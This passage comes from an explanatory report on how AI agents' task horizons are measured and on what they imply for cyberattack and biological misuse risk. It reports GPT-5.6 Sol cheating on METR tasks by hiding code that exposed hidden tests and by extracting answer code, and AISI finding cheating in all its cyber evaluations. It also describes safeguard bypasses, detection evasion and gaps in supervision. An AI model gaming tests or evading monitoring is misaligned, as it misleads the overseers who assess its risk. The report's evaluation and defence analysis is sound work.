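5. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

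probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve but infers difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR measures it by how long tasks take people. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its chance of success is about 80% on a four-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and about 20% on a 64-hour task, which is two doublings longer.

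A model's time horizon measures how much human labour the model can replace, according to a note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors (METR, 2026). A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours, as people often assume. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project probably less.

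A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
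| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update that METR (2026) released in January with a larger set of tasks. GPT-5 had scored only 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with a member of METR, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 4 hours 16 minutes.

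These revisions are small compared with the growth. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months.

Other estimates of the doubling time differ mainly in their start year. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the trend had sped up in 2024. With the January 2026 task set, METR got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A figure of about four months is also common, and Epoch's index supports it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is critical of METR's chart, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index rises around 15 points a year, which implies three doublings a year, or one every four months. This is not independent confirmation,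 because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

The choice between these rates has a large effect on forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours of Opus 4.6:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

If the horizon doubles every 89 days from February 2026, it reaches a working month in about 11 months, in January 2027. If it doubles every four months, it gets there in 15 months, in May 2027, and if it doubles every seven, in 27 months, in spring 2028.

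In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) gives a reason to distrust any such extrapolation. He recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

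The easy stretch does not explain the recent speed-up, because the fastest growth came after models had crossed it. The horizon went from 3.5 minutes to an hour between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every five and a half months. It then went from one hour to twelve in less than a year, at a little over three months per doubling. Fithian's result is still a good reason not to assume that the next tenfold gain will be as hard, or as easy, as the last one.

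### Where the measurement runs out

METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The critique *How to game the METR plot* had similarly complained that only 14 tasks in the 2025 results fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons at the time. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

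The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, which can make a task that several people failed look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

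The trend should be more reliable than the individual horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for example if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The horizon depended almost entirely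 on how to score those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first probably understates what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. The last counts work Sol never did. Discarding the runs where it cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

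METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at judgement too, but nobody has a good way to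 express that progress as a task length in hours.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but later tests found similar limits. METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models work from its own office and none met the standard it expects of employees.

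Horizons also vary by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Naam's main criticism is that AI agents succeed far less often on real work than METR's chart suggests. He uses the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes and which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, it was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On real work inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in OpenAI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from Epoch's index and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long.

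Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. Those would take less than a year at one doubling every four months, though Naam thinks the 80% horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than that.

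OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

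Fitting METR's curve through each month's two figures gives rough estimates of the horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% estimate is weak because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% mark is far outside the range they cover. Still, it is consistent with Naam's view that agents have improved more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones.

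Flawed tasks may account for some of that. If 15% of requests were too vague to fulfil or relied on a broken tool, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because a handful of faulty tasks could change it a great deal. A task's length explains only part of its difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

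### What a longer horizon means for danger

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, but METR does use horizons when it judges risk. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors. The risks were that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. The horizon supports an inability argument, since either project would probably take a skilled person far longer than three hours.

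The argument gets harder to make as horizons grow, both because the margin shrinks and because the horizons become harder to measure. METR had no horizon it could trust for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the assumption that nothing unusual has happened, which a safety test is supposed to check.

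A longer horizon can increase danger in two ways. It lets agents carry out longer harmful projects, such as an intrusion in which each step depends on what the last one uncovered. It also encourages people to leave agents alone for longer, as Greenblatt expects. Speed makes long gaps in supervision riskier, because an agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a 16-hour task in just over three hours, and a supervisor who checks twice a day could miss all of it.

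Some harmful work does not need a long horizon. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them separately. Similarly, sending personalised fraud messages to a million people is a short task repeated a million times. A model with a horizon of a few minutes could already help with that, so the rising chart is of little use in judging this kind of harm. The chart is most informative about harms that take a long chain of dependent steps on a computer, and it covers none of the physical work that other harms require.

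Reliability is the other reason for doubt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticised METR's graph in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) and returned to it in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). The second piece includes the objection that a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks can be transformative or disastrous, depending on how people use the system. A researcher who checks every result can keep the successes and discard the rest. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%, and METR's chart does not show how far away that is.

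This is a sound objection to predictions that agents are about to replace whole departments. It is much less reassuring about deliberate harm, because a criminal can work like the researcher. Someone trying to break into a computer knows when an attempt has worked and can discard the failures. If attempts were independent, three tries at 50% would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. In practice repetition helps less, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. With GPT-5's pattern of always succeeding on one third of tasks, never on another third and half the time on the rest, three tries would raise the success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, and more tries could never raise it above 67%. But an attacker willing to rob any of a hundred companies can move on to another when one break-in fails.

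Low reliability protects people better when an attacker gets only one chance. If a plan has five stages and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each, the whole plan works about a third of the time. At 50% per stage, it works about 3% of the time. The chance of success rises sharply if the agent can repeat a failed stage without anyone noticing. Monitoring that catches the first failed attempt is therefore a strong safeguard against an unreliable agent, but it helps less as agents start to succeed on the first try.

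## Cyberattack, where new skills serve attackers and defenders

Breaking into a company's network is the kind of long, step-by-step computer work that METR's chart describes best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, tests how far AI agents get in such attacks without human help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing models on short tasks that each test one skill. The success rate on its apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK technology ministry's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

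AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new rate. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, although AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models, which was the same problem METR had.

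### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

Short tasks don't require linking many steps together, so AISI built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. "Zero Energy", the hardest, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

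| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (May 2026) | Finished 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (May 2026) | Finished 3 of 10, after none in April |
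| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no hints about how to do it.

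Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models came out about ten weeks apart, so the time and cost of a typical success both fell by more than 60% in that period.

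Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same summer, failed every time, and that difference is too large to be luck.

### Why long attacks can suddenly start to work

Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that each has the same chance of success, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then:

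chance of finishing = (chance per step)³²

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 3% chance of finishing the attack, while one that succeeds 98% of the time has a 52% chance. A tester who ran ten attempts with the first model would most likely see ten failures and might conclude that it could not carry out the attack. With the second, the tester would see about five successes. The two models would look fairly similar on a test of single steps.

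The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model cannot recover from an error, but neither assumption is quite true. The formula also fits AISI's own results poorly. If all steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply about 95% success per step, and it should have finished about one run in five, but it finished none of ten. The chance of that happening by bad luck is only about 9%, so a few hard steps late in the attack are a more likely explanation. That makes sudden progress even more likely, because a model that learns to complete one hard step may then get through all the easier ones that follow.

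Recovery from errors matters even more. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry each failed step once, with the same independent chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 3% to 72%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A model that detects its mistakes and tries again could therefore look like one with far more skill.

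Defenders can take those retries away. In The Last Ones, a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If each step instead carried a 5% chance that someone noticed and shut the attacker out, even an attacker who never made a mistake would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time. The risk of being caught compounds over a long attack just as an unreliable agent's errors do, so fairly modest monitoring can stop even a reliable agent, provided that somebody acts on the alarm.

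### What the simulations leave out

The Zero Energy range ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team to act on alarms or respond to incidents. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. One standard Windows protection did not work in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services, which most real companies depend on.

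The most awkward flaw was a misconfigured router, which accidentally let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the test therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The December result shows what the models could do once they had access to the network, which is less than a complete attack from the internet. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

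AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post. This is reasonable for the models' general ability, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve the results. The claim is weaker for the network AISI meant to build, because nobody knows how often the models would have solved it with the router set up correctly. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which further weakens the earlier scores.

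Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Many of those networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

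The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, supports his caution about evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on tasks about avoiding detection the two scored 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Avoiding detection, the ability that improved least, matters most against a network that people are monitoring, and AISI's ranges do not measure it.

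OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to dangerous capabilities, rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that in August OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI gave the model that rating in September.

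As part of its evidence, OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it is disclosing to the software's maintainers. Finding these new flaws is hard to explain as memorisation. It does not contradict Irregular's result, because finding a new flaw in a widely used program is only part of breaking into a well-defended organisation, and the two companies tested different targets.

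Safeguards restrict most customers' access to these abilities in public use. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter limits and requires extra vetting for wider access. It is less clear how well such limits work. AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not verify the final ones. The argument that Astra is safe therefore already relies more on controls than on the model being unable to carry out attacks.

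### Finding the flaws first

The misconfigured router also shows how the same skill helps defenders. AISI's reviewers had missed it, and the NCSC had found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models found a route in every completed run. A company that paid $168 to have a model attack a copy of its network could get a list of flaws to fix before criminals found them.

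Some defenders already use AI to find and fix flaws. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for errors, and found and fixed several real ones. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots have found and fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Paul Chichester of the NCSC says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that some of the flaws found in government systems would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

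The largest effort of this kind is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to major technology companies and some 40 other organisations, rather than releasing it to everyone, so that they could secure important software first. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla had early access to the model, and a single release of its Firefox browser that month fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

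But Anthropic also said that software maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found by then. Many had been found only weeks earlier, so the figure is not a fair measure of the project's eventual success. It does show that the delay came after discovery. A model can produce reports faster than volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time can check them, then write and test repairs. Mozilla has paid engineers and can update millions of browsers automatically, so Firefox is close to the best case for defenders.

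The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compares AI with *fuzzers*, an earlier generation of automated bug-finding tools that run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it fail. Fuzzers also caused alarm because criminals could use them, but they became a routine part of software development and helped defenders more than attackers. A software owner can run a fuzzer before release and fix a flaw for all users at once. By 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers on open-source software, had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

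The comparison holds well for finding bugs, and a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggests that AI can also speed up repairs. The contest ended in August 2025, about eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Automated systems from seven teams found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them at an average cost of $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the previous year's round, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

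The comparison is less convincing for the rest of an attack. A fuzzer lists faults, but a skilled person still has to use one to break in. The Astra models also broke in themselves, partly by exploiting how the machines were set up, which software makers cannot fix for their customers. The older tools helped defenders partly because few people had the skill to exploit the faults these tools found. If AI removes that shortage, the defenders' advantage depends much more on how quickly they install fixes.

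### Slow repairs and open models

Attackers were getting faster before the newest models came out. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. It now advises organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. That is realistic for a browser that updates itself, but much less so for a hospital that must test updates on medical equipment before installing them.

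Some systems cannot be protected just by patching faster. In an interview with BCS, the British computing society, the intelligence agency GCHQ pointed to industrial control systems in utilities, transport and healthcare that were not originally designed with security in mind. Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI* reports a similar warning about equipment with long update cycles from the cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or taking them offline. That advice is sound, but expensive for an organisation whose essential services run on those systems.

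The NCSC therefore expects a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that cannot. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities could make a bank safer and a small water company less safe, because attackers who find the bank too difficult can look for easier targets. An average over the whole economy would hide this difference and would be the wrong measure of the risk of a disaster, which depends more on the weakest important systems.

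Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack an equivalent model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that lasts by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

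The open-weight models were also cheap to run. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on The Last Ones, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus. Safeguards barely affected the tests, and users with access to the weights can often remove them. Companies can ban criminals they find using their closed models, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

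If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, they will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The NCSC's Haigh expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Both estimates are uncertain. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart also found in a joint assessment that Kimi K3, a more recent open model, still trailed the leading US models.

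Defenders can update browsers and phones in a few months, and probably repair the most important open-source programs, but replacing the control systems of a power station takes far longer. How much the lag helps therefore depends on what defenders do with early access, and on whether the organisations with the oldest equipment get any.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

If criminals were already using AI's new skills, the record of real attacks should contain some trace of it. In one of the better-documented cases, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but the attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

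A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre blamed software that lets AI models operate existing hacking tools, combined with cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private security companies were tracking a rise as well. Unlike the NCSC, these companies sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in the threat.

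Six days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, does not give the number of attacks, so the comparison is hard to interpret. An increase from one attack a month to seven would fit his statement, and so would an increase from 100 to 700.

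The claim could also be true if attacks had risen steadily and very fast, with no special event in November. If the number of attacks doubled every month, each month's count would be greater than the total for the previous six, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 is slightly less than 1. If the monthly number had instead been flat through October, it must have jumped more than sixfold in November.

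The nearest published count covers September 2025 to August 2026, a period that ended just before the rise began. In that year, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Testing Burnham's claim would require the NCSC to publish monthly numbers, its rule for calling an attack AI-assisted, and the total number of attacks with and without AI.

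The total number of attacks matters because attackers may just be switching to AI. A gang that attacked 50 companies by hand last year and 50 with AI this year adds 50 to the count of AI-assisted attacks without doing any more harm. Investigators may also be getting better at recognising AI use, especially now that the NCSC has described what to look for. Both effects could occur alongside a real increase in attacks, and neither would explain the NCSC's observation that attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

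Another mistake is to blame AI for ordinary failures. Burnham spoke during a series of outages around the world, including a nationwide halt to flights in the United States. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the US transportation secretary later attributed the halt to an improperly configured router. As with the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, an ordinary error caused a disruption that people could easily have mistaken for an attack.

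AI's role in the late-November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is uncertain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham told the committee the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, while his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. The government has not identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. If officials infer AI use from speed, they will miss slow attacks that used AI and may wrongly count fast ones that relied on conventional automation.

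The department took online services down for days. Pensions and benefits still arrived on time, and by early December the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. The disruption was serious for people who needed those services, but far less severe than the catastrophe predicted in the strongest version of the argument.

Attackers have also used AI less inventively so far than the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new. Its annual review found that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. There are exceptions at the level of individual flaws. Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted a first campaign built on a previously unknown flaw that AI had exploited. But most attackers appear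 to be using AI to try familiar methods on more targets.

That is some comfort, because defenders already know the remedies for familiar methods. It is also a reason not to rely on the models' remaining weaknesses, since an attacker who only needs to find an unpatched system does not need Astra. A cheap open model that works through thousands of organisations can do a lot of damage even if most of its attempts fail. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says there is "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He attributes this to old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale.

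## Biology, where test scores and laboratory results diverge

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon requires someone to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory. Developers still test their models' biological abilities mostly with written questions and computer tasks, which are safer and much faster than laboratory work. Models now beat specialists on many of these tests, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI did not clearly outperform novices who had only the internet.

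### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, including how to work out why an experiment has failed. Specialists scored 21.1% on its text-only questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A post by METR (2026) recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the VCT and three newer tests:

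| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, partly with images | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% |

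The model outscored every specialist on all four tests, except for one who had answered only two questions on the last test. A score near 50% can beat specialists because the questions are very hard, and one format requires selecting every correct answer. But the model still gets nearly half the questions wrong. A specialist may notice a wrong answer, but a novice is much less likely to.

These tests measure knowledge, and Reflection AI cautions that a VCT score does not show an ability to misuse biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to real work, with three tasks that combine biology and programming. Leading AI agents beat the median specialist on all three. In a separate check, a model wrote a program that made a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure, which suggests that machines could eventually replace some hands-on skill.

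Biology tests also become saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can no longer learn anything about new models from many tasks. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

### From a model's score to a person's

The risk of misuse by novices depends on *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the best alternative, such as internet search. The first studies found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and that a RAND exercise found AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

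Newer models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat specialists who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

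*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites another study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. The difference in success rates is smaller than that figure suggests, because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group. The effect is still large, but it was measured on written plans that nobody had to carry out.

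### Eight weeks in a laboratory

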